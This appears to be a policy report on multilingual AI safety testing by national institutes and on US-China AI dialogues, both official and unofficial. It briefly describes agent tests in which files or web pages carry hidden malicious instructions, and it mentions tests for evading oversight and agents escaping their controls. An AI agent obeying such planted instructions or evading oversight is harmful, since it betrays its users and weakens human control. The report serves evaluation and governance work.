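| Mandarin | Australia | 10.6% | Both models objected to revenge on a drug buyer who had not paid, but not to the drug deal |
| Telugu | Canada | 15.0% | More than three-quarters of one model's answers were in English |

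The overall rates understate the problem. The two models gave 800 answers to 400 of the Japanese prompts, and people found 111 of the answers unacceptable. The automated judge missed 59 of those 111, more than half. It still agreed with people on more than 92% of all the answers, because most were harmless and easy to mark.

The judge could also be biased. One prompt asked for a ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The judge accepted an English version with a hero named Caleb but rejected a Farsi version with a hero who had an Afghan name, on the grounds that it endorsed illegal weapons.

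The human judgments were imperfect too. The Farsi and Telugu results rest on one annotator each. French and English annotators disagreed on whether similar answers contained enough detail to help a criminal. The annotators could also see the machine's verdicts, which may have nudged them towards agreeing. In the next exercise, Singapore kept the machine's verdicts apart from the main marking sheet.

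### What this means for language staff

Governments planning such tests should bring in linguists while writing the questions. A translator given a finished English prompt can translate the words but may be unable to make it a sensible test in another country. Canada's staff recommended considering local law and culture from the start, and Singapore's staff suggested agreeing in advance on how to translate words such as "forge" so that they sound equally suspicious in every language.

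In the Japanese sample, the automated judge never rejected an answer that people accepted, so scarce linguists could have skipped its rejections and spent their time on its approvals, which needed careful reading. In Kiswahili, though, it sometimes rejected answers that people considered fine. An institute would have to check a sample by hand in each language before deciding which of the judge's decisions to trust.

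Two linguists per language would be much better than one, because with only one, nobody can tell whether an answer was hard to judge or the annotator was careless. They also need permission to question the rules. Under Singapore's guide, an answer that explained how to make a fake video of a public figure counted as acceptable because it included a warning. Canada's Cantonese annotator applied the rule but noted that it was questionable. Discussions during the marking led the institutes to add a category for answers that were neither acceptable nor unacceptable, such as gibberish.

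The language skills often came from immigrant communities. Australia judged models' answers in Mandarin, and Canada judged those in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, with no institute from China, Iran or India taking part. This is a practical way for a country to test models in a rival's language, though a Mandarin speaker in Australia may not find the same answers offensive or dangerous as one in Chengdu would.

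### Testing agents

The third exercise dealt with AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Britain's cybersecurity tests and the tests Singapore led on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In the Singapore-led tests, each agent received 156 tasks in each of nine languages and could use simulated tools, such as email and banking software. Some tasks were plainly criminal. Others were harmless but involved a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction. Still others were easy to get wrong, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

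The better agent passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14% to 35%. These results look far worse than those for conversation, partly because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed for these reasons.

Translation was harder too, because the tools were computer code. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent could not find that person. The institutes agreed to translate only what programmers in each country would normally write in their own language. They relied heavily on machine translation for first drafts and could not test every translated tool, so some differences in results between languages may come from faulty tools.

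One automated judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and a second disagreed on 23–41%. The rates were highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. People also disagreed with each other, for example on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Officials who define a reportable AI incident will face similar disputes.

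### Who runs the tests

Other countries contributed more this time. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, France supplied an existing set of tests and tried different instructions for the automated judge, and South Korea found that larger models were generally safer. The same seven South Koreans and four Kenyans are listed as contributors to both the language and the agent tests, a kind of continuity that foreign ministries lose when officers rotate.

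Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) are more critical. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, they compared the institutes' documented roles in all three exercises and found that the lead institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew from marking Kiswahili answers to writing tasks, but no public record shows it running a model. In their view, a country in that position takes part without gaining the power to decide what counts as dangerous or to repeat the test later. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

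Canada, a rich country, is not recorded as running any models either, so poverty alone does not explain the division of labour. Adan and colleagues accept that both countries may have chosen their roles. Central testing also has advantages, as the Group of Scientific Experts found when it gave up having several data centres. But the group's member states could obtain the recordings and check the centre's work. Singapore published the language prompts and its testing software, so others with the computing power can do some of the same checking.

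Each government seems to have paid its own staff, while Singapore provided the platform. This arrangement is cheap and quick to set up, but a country whose budget covers only annotators will continue to contribute only annotation.

### China's counterpart

China was not a founding member of the network and was not among the ten members that UK AISI listed in 2026. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes how Beijing positioned a new body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), to claim a place in international discussions. CnAISDA launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris.

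CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development and calls the body an association. Its Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", with development before *anquan* (safety). "Network" describes the structure more accurately, because CnAISDA links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls it a loose network without a secretariat.

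*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, concludes that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. CnAISDA also advises the government. It does not appear to be set up to test models itself, although some of its members do. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear. A foreign institute could not assume that an understanding with CnAISDA would bind any Chinese ministry or company.

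The people involved in CnAISDA may matter more than the organisation itself. They include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as a victory for experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks. They also suspect that the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions, because the government's priority at home was economic growth.

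CnAISDA has since become a platform for Chinese companies. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025, companies repeated their earlier safety commitments under its name, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek did not join them this time. CnAISDA could not bring in one of China's best-known developers, so its authority over the others is limited.

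Experts at its member institutions have proposed technical contacts with the United States. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that in May 2026 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to share evaluation methods, but said that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington had defined alone. The AI institutes' joint testing exercises would give her grounds for concern, because their leaders set the scoring rules.

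Parallel testing could avoid this problem. A Chinese institute could run the published Mandarin prompts, have its own staff mark the answers, and compare the results with Australia's. Neither side would need to reveal a dangerous test or give the other access to anything.

### A scientific report without a government veto

Governments also need a shared account of research they did not carry out themselves. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, they commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Britain pays for the secretariat, which is part of its AI Security Institute.

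Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of the advisory panel for the first full report. China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the independent experts who write the report decide its content, and no government can remove any of it.

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, scientists write the long reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, in meetings that last for days. The scientists can object to wording that the science does not support. In 2014 governments still removed charts of emissions by country income group from one summary, because some governments feared the figures would be used against them in climate talks.

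Under the climate procedure, a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily call it foreign propaganda a year later. This is a large benefit, but the procedure is slow, with several years between major reports. AI changes too fast for that. Bengio's team published two short updates in late 2025 because even a yearly report was falling behind. The faster process, however, lets a government withdraw its support. The United States took part in the first report but declined to back the second, which China supported. This did not change the text, but it gave American officials less reason to use it.

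In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to set up its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. More than 2,600 people applied. The Secretary-General proposed the members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The members include Bengio, two Americans and two Chinese.

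The panel may have no more than two members from any country, so it is much more representative than the network of institutes. It must produce a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but does not tell governments what to do. Its first assignment was a report for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva. The panel does no testing of its own, so it depends on research by companies, universities and institutes. Its reports also overlap with Bengio's, and diplomats from small countries may struggle to read both.

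### Do negotiators use the findings?

The best evidence that the International AI Safety Report has Chinese readers is an essay citing it from CICIR, the institute where Liu Chong works. CICIR published the essay on 13 May 2026, as President Trump's visit to China began. According to the newsletter article, CICIR used the report to argue that general-purpose AI was advancing quickly and that managing its risks had become a global issue. It gave Anthropic's Mythos model as an example and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial problems.

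CICIR, an institute close to China's security services, was thus willing to rely on a report led by a Canadian and funded by Britain. Chinese participation in the panel may have made this easier. But CICIR took a very general point from the report, which it could have found in many other places, and drew its own conclusion that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules. The citation does not show that anyone preparing the official talks had read the report or changed a position because of it.

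The report's length is an obstacle. Appearing with Bengio in Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying joked that the Chinese translation was about 400 pages long and that she had not finished it. Negotiators are likely to read even less, and they need answers to narrower questions, such as whether two laboratories would agree that an agent had escaped its controls.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies, published a brief on biological, chemical and cyber risks in July 2026. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites the ten-language joint test when discussing how changing languages can weaken a model's safeguards. Companies can act on such a finding without waiting for a treaty. No published agreement between governments appears to be based on the joint tests so far.

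Findings probably reach officials more often through people than through documents. Andrew Yao was a senior adviser to the first International AI Safety Report and is a leading figure in CnAISDA. Xue Lan can take an argument from an international meeting to the State Council's staff. Britain's institute is part of a government department, so its researchers can brief a delegation directly. Personal contact is quick, but outsiders cannot see what officials are told, and it depends on a few people keeping the trust of both their scientific colleagues and their own government.

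## The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua

Unofficial dialogues depend even more on personal contact. The best-documented dialogue between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security began in October 2019, four years before the two countries' presidents agreed that their governments should discuss AI. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, runs it with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Some of those involved claim that it prepared the ground for the presidents' 2024 statement on AI and nuclear weapons.

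### Former officials, retired officers and a mining magnate

The idea for the dialogue came up in July 2019, when CISS held a session on AI at a forum in Beijing. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a webinar with members of both teams, Xiao Qian of CISS recalls that Brookings then approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue for Brookings, says people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race while the two countries had hardly any way to discuss it. He feared each would misread what the other was building. He wanted to start with two countries because he thought useful rules on nuclear weapons had begun between two superpowers and spread from there.

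The teams have met in neutral countries, and online during the pandemic. The February rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026 took place in Munich, where the annual security conference already attracts many of the people the teams want to see. The thirteenth round was in Dubai in November 2025.

Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, was the Pentagon's top policy official under President Biden. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman have also worked in government. Tucker Hamilton, who co-chaired a session in 2025, used to run AI testing for the US Air Force. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 members of the Chinese team, including two retired senior colonels, and ends the list with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Liu Chong is among those named, so when he later called for shared risk terms, he already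 knew how hard it had been for the two teams to agree on terminology.

Only one of the 17, Liu Wei, is listed as running a technical laboratory. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, complained that most participants in such dialogues came from foreign policy and the military, which kept the talks on geopolitics rather than technical safety. Sun is on the Tsinghua team, so this was partly self-criticism. The organisers seem to have responded, as CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) reports that Michael Sellitto, who handles geopolitics and security policy at Anthropic, chaired the session on ranking AI risks.

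The three Chinese speakers at the 2025 webinar all answered in English. This is convenient for the Americans, but it leaves most of the language work to the Chinese side and gives the Americans less practice with Chinese terms than New START's negotiators had with Russian ones.

Two private donors have paid for the meetings: the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate. Forrest sometimes speaks at the meetings and has his own slogan for military AI, "no harm to citizens". His company, Fortescue, sells most of its iron ore to China, so he has a commercial as well as a humanitarian interest in calm relations. Kahl stressed Brookings' independence when introducing Forrest. There is no sign that Forrest's business shaped the agenda, but an American critic of the dialogue would certainly raise his commercial interest.

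### Memos, dinners and imaginary wars

The teams published nothing about their work for the first few years. Meserole thinks this reduced the pressure, because nobody had to perform for an audience at home. He also credits the dinners and side conversations at the early meetings, which meant people already knew each other when the pandemic moved the dialogue online.

Before the first rounds, the two sides exchanged memos. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If American officers believe that the Chinese military doesn't understand these failures, they will expect it to field unsafe systems quickly, and some will argue that the United States has to cut corners too. Chinese officers can reason the same way about the Americans. Once each side had read the other's list of these failures, that argument was harder to make. But the memos could show only that the experts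 understood the problem, and generals under pressure might still ignore them.

The teams also worked through hypothetical crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies war games at the Hoover Institution, started with short cases, and even the first set included AI and nuclear use. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. The two sides took turns proposing cases, which showed each team what the other feared most. When they met in person, they moved on to full games in which Americans and Chinese on the same team tried to stop an AI system's mistake from turning into a war.

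Players who don't have to defend their own country can admit that its systems might fail. But the design makes agreement easier than it would be in a real crisis, when each government knows whose weapon went off and must answer to its public. Schneider says the games also showed where the two sides disagreed or had misunderstood each other.

Another series of talks used a similar game with a more practical result. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes the talks without naming the organisers. In one scenario, a faulty algorithm causes a weapon from "Blue-Land" or "Green-Land" to kill a pilot from the other country. The players realised that nobody would believe this explanation, since a country can't prove that the death was an accident unless it has kept good records of how it built and tested the weapon. The group then drafted guidelines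 for testing and for investigating incidents.

These talks weren't always friendly. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, one Chinese participant suggested a safety level of 75%, then asked whether that would mean "one dead American". The American who told the story wasn't sure the participant was joking.

### How the results reach officials

Governments don't have to read what the experts produce, so the experts take it to officials themselves. The Americans in the Thailand talks met Pentagon officials beforehand to explain their plans and were due to see them again afterwards. One of the Americans said that former officials can also brief their old colleagues "over a beer". Kahl and Hass have similar contacts, although neither has said publicly whom he briefs.

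The Chinese team's route to officials is more formal. The Tsinghua centre says in its profile that the foreign, science and finance ministries commission research from it, so its staff deal regularly with officials. The two teams have also presented their work directly to diplomats. In September 2025, Xiao and Edelman described it at a Minderoo event in New York attended by government representatives from the United States, Britain, Kenya and Denmark (CISS, 2025).

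Members of both teams have also written for publication, for example in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson). Outsiders can check a paper more easily than an informal conversation, but a paper is probably less likely to change an official's mind.

### Did the experts bring about the nuclear statement?

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before.

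The experts had reached the same view earlier. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, five years of discussions in the dialogue laid the groundwork for the presidents' decision. Kahl is more careful, saying only that participants in the dialogue agreed on the principle and that the presidents later endorsed it. Forrest traces the statement to the glossary of AI terms, which is the least likely account. The glossary came out in August 2024, but Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* says the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so negotiations began long before the glossary was published.

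The order of events fits the other two versions, but it also fits an explanation in which the experts made little difference.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | The dialogue begins |
| 2022 | The United States publicly commits itself to keeping humans involved in decisions on nuclear use |
| June 2023 | Sullivan calls for a global accord on the same principle |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to official talks on AI, but set up no formal talks on AI in nuclear command |
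| April 2024 | Brookings publishes the experts' common understanding |
| May 2024 | The two governments discuss AI in Geneva |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi make their statement in Lima |

It isn't clear when the experts agreed that humans must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They discussed nuclear use in their first scenarios, but the earliest dated account of this common understanding seems to be Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, from 5 April 2024. CISS published its own report on the dialogue a day later and did not mention nuclear decisions. Official talks were only weeks away, so the Chinese team may have been careful not to get ahead of its government.

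Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* points out that the American government had already made the commitment on its own, so it did not need persuading. Sullivan had also sought a wider agreement, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. If the dialogue influenced anyone, it must have been someone in Beijing.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that each country had its own reasons to keep humans in charge of missile launches, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Asialink treats China's decision to agree as more significant, because Beijing tends to distrust American proposals for reducing risks. Russia had also opposed similar wording in international bodies, so agreeing with Washington would show that China differed from Moscow. The two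 accounts are compatible, since China may not have wanted to let a machine launch its missiles but still needed a year to decide whether to say so alongside the United States.

Private experts could have helped with that decision. Chinese members who had discussed the idea with Americans for years could have told their officials that it was probably not a trap, and explained what the wording would and would not rule out. But Sullivan was due to keep discussing the subject with Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official, after the November 2023 summit. That official channel is a simpler explanation of how the two sides reached an agreement.

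The wording doesn't settle the matter either. The experts' text is close to the presidents', but the United States, Britain and France had already promised, in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to maintain "human control". Either the experts or the American negotiators could have taken the phrase from that paper.

Better evidence would be a Chinese ministry paper that cites the dialogue, or a statement that it changed a position, made by an official on either side who has no stake in the dialogue's reputation. An unusual phrase that appeared first in the experts' drafts and then in the negotiators' would also help. Historians found some evidence of this kind for the Soviet Union, including the transcript in which Gorbachev apparently underlined passages, but only after the state collapsed and some of its archives opened.

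The teams had also agreed that weapons with AI should follow the laws of war and operate under human oversight, but the two presidents endorsed only the nuclear principle, which the White House was already promoting. This suggests that the American government's priorities determined which ideas reached the summit. The dialogue probably made the statement a little easier for Beijing to accept, but the public evidence doesn't support the claim that it laid the groundwork.

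Official diplomacy has since influenced the unofficial dialogue as well. In Dubai the experts started their discussion of AI and nuclear weapons from the presidents' Lima statement, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, which leaves plenty to discuss. For example, an AI system that wrongly reports incoming missiles could mislead the human who decides. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He would go through the systems and identify the risk at each step, which is slow work that private experts have time for.

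### A dozen other dialogues

Concordia AI has counted 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, according to an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety. Not all 12 involve Americans.

The scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, include Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. They publish a joint statement soon after they meet. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The scientists can judge whether a red line makes technical sense, and their names attract attention. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams know more about how a defence ministry would react. They also had years to test an idea in private before endorsing it publicly, whereas a group that publishes after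 every meeting has to find something to agree on in a few days.

Companies play a larger part in the dialogue that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private American organisation, runs with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The Chinese delegation in October 2025 included the head of a semiconductor company. The committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) lists the delegates and the recommendations they agreed on. The delegates wanted the two countries to promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres, and leading laboratories and safety experts to discuss loss of control away from the pressures of the bilateral relationship. They also asked the United States to consider easing visa approvals for Chinese AI and chip researchers, and both governments to relax some controls on chips that have no bearing on national security. The last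 request may be sensible, but officials will read it knowing that it would help some of the industries represented in the dialogue.

CISS has taken part in several of these talks. According to CISS (2025), it held four dialogues on AI with European experts from 2024 to 2025, together with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. It held another dialogue on AI with the Carnegie Endowment in April 2025. Other hosts include the Grandview Institute in Beijing, which discussed AI and nuclear security with American experts at a meeting supported by CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation.

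Serving officials sometimes attend too. In August 2026, Chinese government agencies met the Asia Society and other American participants in Beijing for a Track 1.5 dialogue with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

### What 13 people thought was possible

Before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel asked two groups which topics an official AI dialogue should take up. One group was seven former American officials who had joined talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other was six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety work. Both groups rated 12 topics from 1 to 5, first for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make real progress, and then for value in reducing serious risks.

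Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials put only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered them more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics scored highest: AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; the risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

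These numbers are weak evidence. Kimmel found the former officials through his own professional contacts, and the second group through contacts and referrals. With seven respondents, the average moves by almost 0.3 if one person changes a rating by two points. The former officials may also have rated nuclear risk highly partly because Biden and Xi had already agreed on something in that area.

The difference between the groups is still plausible. The former officials had watched Beijing suspend talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and had seen a 2015 promise not to steal commercial secrets by hacking have little effect. People in unofficial dialogues mostly meet Chinese experts who want to talk. These participants may know better what the two countries could agree on, while the former officials may know better what would survive the next crisis. An agenda for official talks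 needs both kinds of judgment.

Kimmel proposes that the US government ask companies and researchers which AI safety measures would fail unless both the US and China took part. It could do this easily, in the same way it asked the public for comments on a planned US-China trade board after the two presidents met in May 2026.

### What sceptics say

One objection is that the Chinese participants aren't independent. Pugwash had the same problem with Soviet delegates, and a centre that takes commissions from ministries can hardly ignore their wishes. The Chinese experts do disagree in public on some questions. At the 2025 webinar, Lu Chuanying doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, and Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believed they would. But they had little to fear from their government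 on this question. On Taiwan or censorship, American participants should assume they are hearing the official position.

That can be useful, because an expert who is close to the government can report what he hears, and his reaction to an idea gives some sense of how officials might respond. The American in the Thailand talks assumed that every meeting included someone gathering intelligence. He didn't mind, since a report through that channel would reach the Chinese government faster. The Americans aren't fully detached from their government either, because former officials often hope to return to it.

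The same people also keep meeting, and they trust each other more each year. Long service helped the Group of Scientific Experts, but old acquaintances may stop asking awkward questions or lose touch with colleagues at home who never attend. It helps to add new members, such as Dong Ting, who joined the Tsinghua side in 2023 through the group on terminology, and Sellitto, who brought in a company's view. The contacts can also continue after someone changes jobs. Meserole left Brookings to run the Frontier Model Forum, so the companies' association now has a director who has spent years talking to Chinese security experts.

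The most serious criticism is that talk replaces action. Kimmel reports that American hawks think Beijing gains from long negotiations because they delay changes it doesn't want. He adds that either government may want talks mainly to look responsible. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) note another complaint, that the United States has to make concessions just to get a meeting. These arguments apply more strongly to official talks. Congress has no reason to delay a law because professors are meeting in Munich, although a government could cite their meetings as proof that it is acting.

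Edelman answers the sceptics in Brookings' Geneva conversation with a modest claim. He says an unofficial dialogue never has more access than an official one, but it may produce better ideas, which governments can adopt or disown as they like. Hass admits that some rounds seem to achieve nothing and that progress then comes in sudden steps. He may be right, but the organiser of a failing dialogue would say the same. Donors could ask for a firmer test, such as writing down a list of proposals before each summit and comparing it with the official text afterwards.

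### What the law allows

Private Americans who talk to Chinese experts sometimes worry about the Logan Act. Congress passed it in 1799, after George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor, went to Paris on his own initiative to make peace with France. The act forbids American citizens to deal with a foreign government without authority if they intend to influence that government in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American policy. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Prosecutors have charged only two people, in 1803 and 1852, and convicted neither.

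Discussing how AI fails with Chinese professors is very different from what the act forbids. The legal risk grows if participants meet serving Chinese officials and urge them to resist an American demand. Participants can reduce the risk by telling the State Department or the Pentagon what they plan to discuss, and by not offering terms on behalf of the United States.

Export controls matter more in practice. Under American rules, explaining controlled technology aloud to a foreign citizen can count as exporting it, whether the conversation takes place in Munich or California. Published research is generally exempt, so an engineer can discuss a public paper on testing but should ask a lawyer before describing unpublished details of how a company trains its models.

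The limits can also change suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the American government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, by mid-July it had lifted the order for Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. An American expert could discuss press reports about Mythos 5 with Chinese colleagues but could not let them test the model.

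Knowledge about safety can also make AI more powerful, and legal advice doesn't change that. Guest and Williams cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method makes a model easier to control but also more useful, including to a rival's military. They recommend discussing topics that reveal less, such as how companies organise outside audits, which red lines governments should set and how to notice when a model behaves unusually. They would also let experts share technical details of tests for whether a model could evade oversight. Following this advice, two laboratories could compare how they decide that a model is too dangerous to release, without revealing how they built their models.

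Chinese participants face vaguer rules and heavier penalties. China revised its law on state secrets in 2024 and extended it to "work secrets", information that is not formally secret but could cause harm if it leaked. A 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law covers documents and data that concern "national security and interests", but doesn't define the phrase closely. People in secret posts may need permission to travel abroad, even for some time after they leave those posts. A retired officer can't always know in advance whether a remark about military AI is legal, so it is safest to repeat what his government has published. This may be one reason the Tsinghua team based its definitions on official papers and some of its members stay anonymous.

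American participants fear consequences too. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) wants researchers from both countries to be able to discuss technical problems without worrying that it will make later travel or academic exchanges harder. She suggests virtual meetings and third countries as safe venues. Meeting in a third country makes it easier for everyone to attend, but participants are still subject to their own country's laws there and have to go home afterwards. The two governments could help by telling participants in writing which topics they don't object to, which would be easy to do and wouldn't commit them to anything.

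## Official talks between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

The Brookings and Tsinghua experts had been meeting for more than four years when their governments first held official talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two technology specialists led the American delegation: Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, officials from China's science and industry ministries, economic planning agency and internet regulator attended in support.

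### One meeting in Geneva

Yang's department handles relations with the United States and does not normally negotiate about AI. When China held similar talks with Britain a year later, it put the head of its arms control department in charge. In the view of Geopolitechs, Beijing saw the Geneva meeting much as it had seen earlier climate talks, partly as a technical discussion and partly as a way to keep relations steady. The Americans came to discuss specific dangers, including China's misuse of AI.

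The Chinese delegation objected to American limits on AI chip exports. It also proposed joint research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Chhabra and Center could hardly have agreed to either, since American policy was to slow China's progress in advanced AI. Beijing also wanted the United Nations to lead on AI rules, which Washington did not endorse.

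Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks six months earlier, which should have been enough time to settle an agenda. The two sides did not settle one, and Hass called the meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings conversation for that reason. He was not in government at the time, and the official accounts were kinder. Washington called the talks "candid and constructive", while Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But diplomats describe most meetings this way, and this one produced no joint statement or project. Geopolitechs defends the meeting as groundwork for further talks, but that defense is less convincing because the two governments later agreed on a second round and never held it.

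### The sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed that their countries should consider the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". Beijing's summary of the meeting also included the point about nuclear weapons, so both governments are on record as having agreed to it.

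They published nothing else on the subject, and did not define "control" or say how either country would check the other's compliance. But the narrow wording made agreement easier. China had declined to sign a broader American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 other governments supported. Whether or not the unofficial dialogue helped, the sentence outlasted the Geneva talks, and Chinese experts were still proposing to build on it in 2026.

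### From Beijing to Washington

After Trump returned to office in 2025, the two governments argued mainly about chips. Official discussion of AI risks resumed only after his visit to Beijing in May 2026. Four days after the visit ended, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not yet formally announced it. Trump told Fox News that the two leaders had discussed guardrails, but that agreeing on them was hard "when we are competing with each other".

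Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, ranking the planned AI talks among the visit's three most important achievements, alongside agreements on trade and investment, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and thought talks could start within four to eight weeks.

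On 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York for the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks, and they discussed AI. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also took part, according to Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion the first dialogue on the subject under the trade mechanism, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. That description was accurate, but it did not mention the earlier talks in Geneva. The ministry that had led the Chinese side there was no longer in charge.

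A person involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the officials' schedule was very tight and that the two countries would take up specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists unsettled questions, including what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report, and how quickly.

Even so, Trump and Xi announced at their Washington summit later that week that their governments had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and would create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

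The two governments issued separate texts. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they differ slightly. The American text prefers the term "super intelligence", and the two texts also differ on timing. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording. The difference did no harm, but a language officer comparing two treaty texts would catch this kind of discrepancy.

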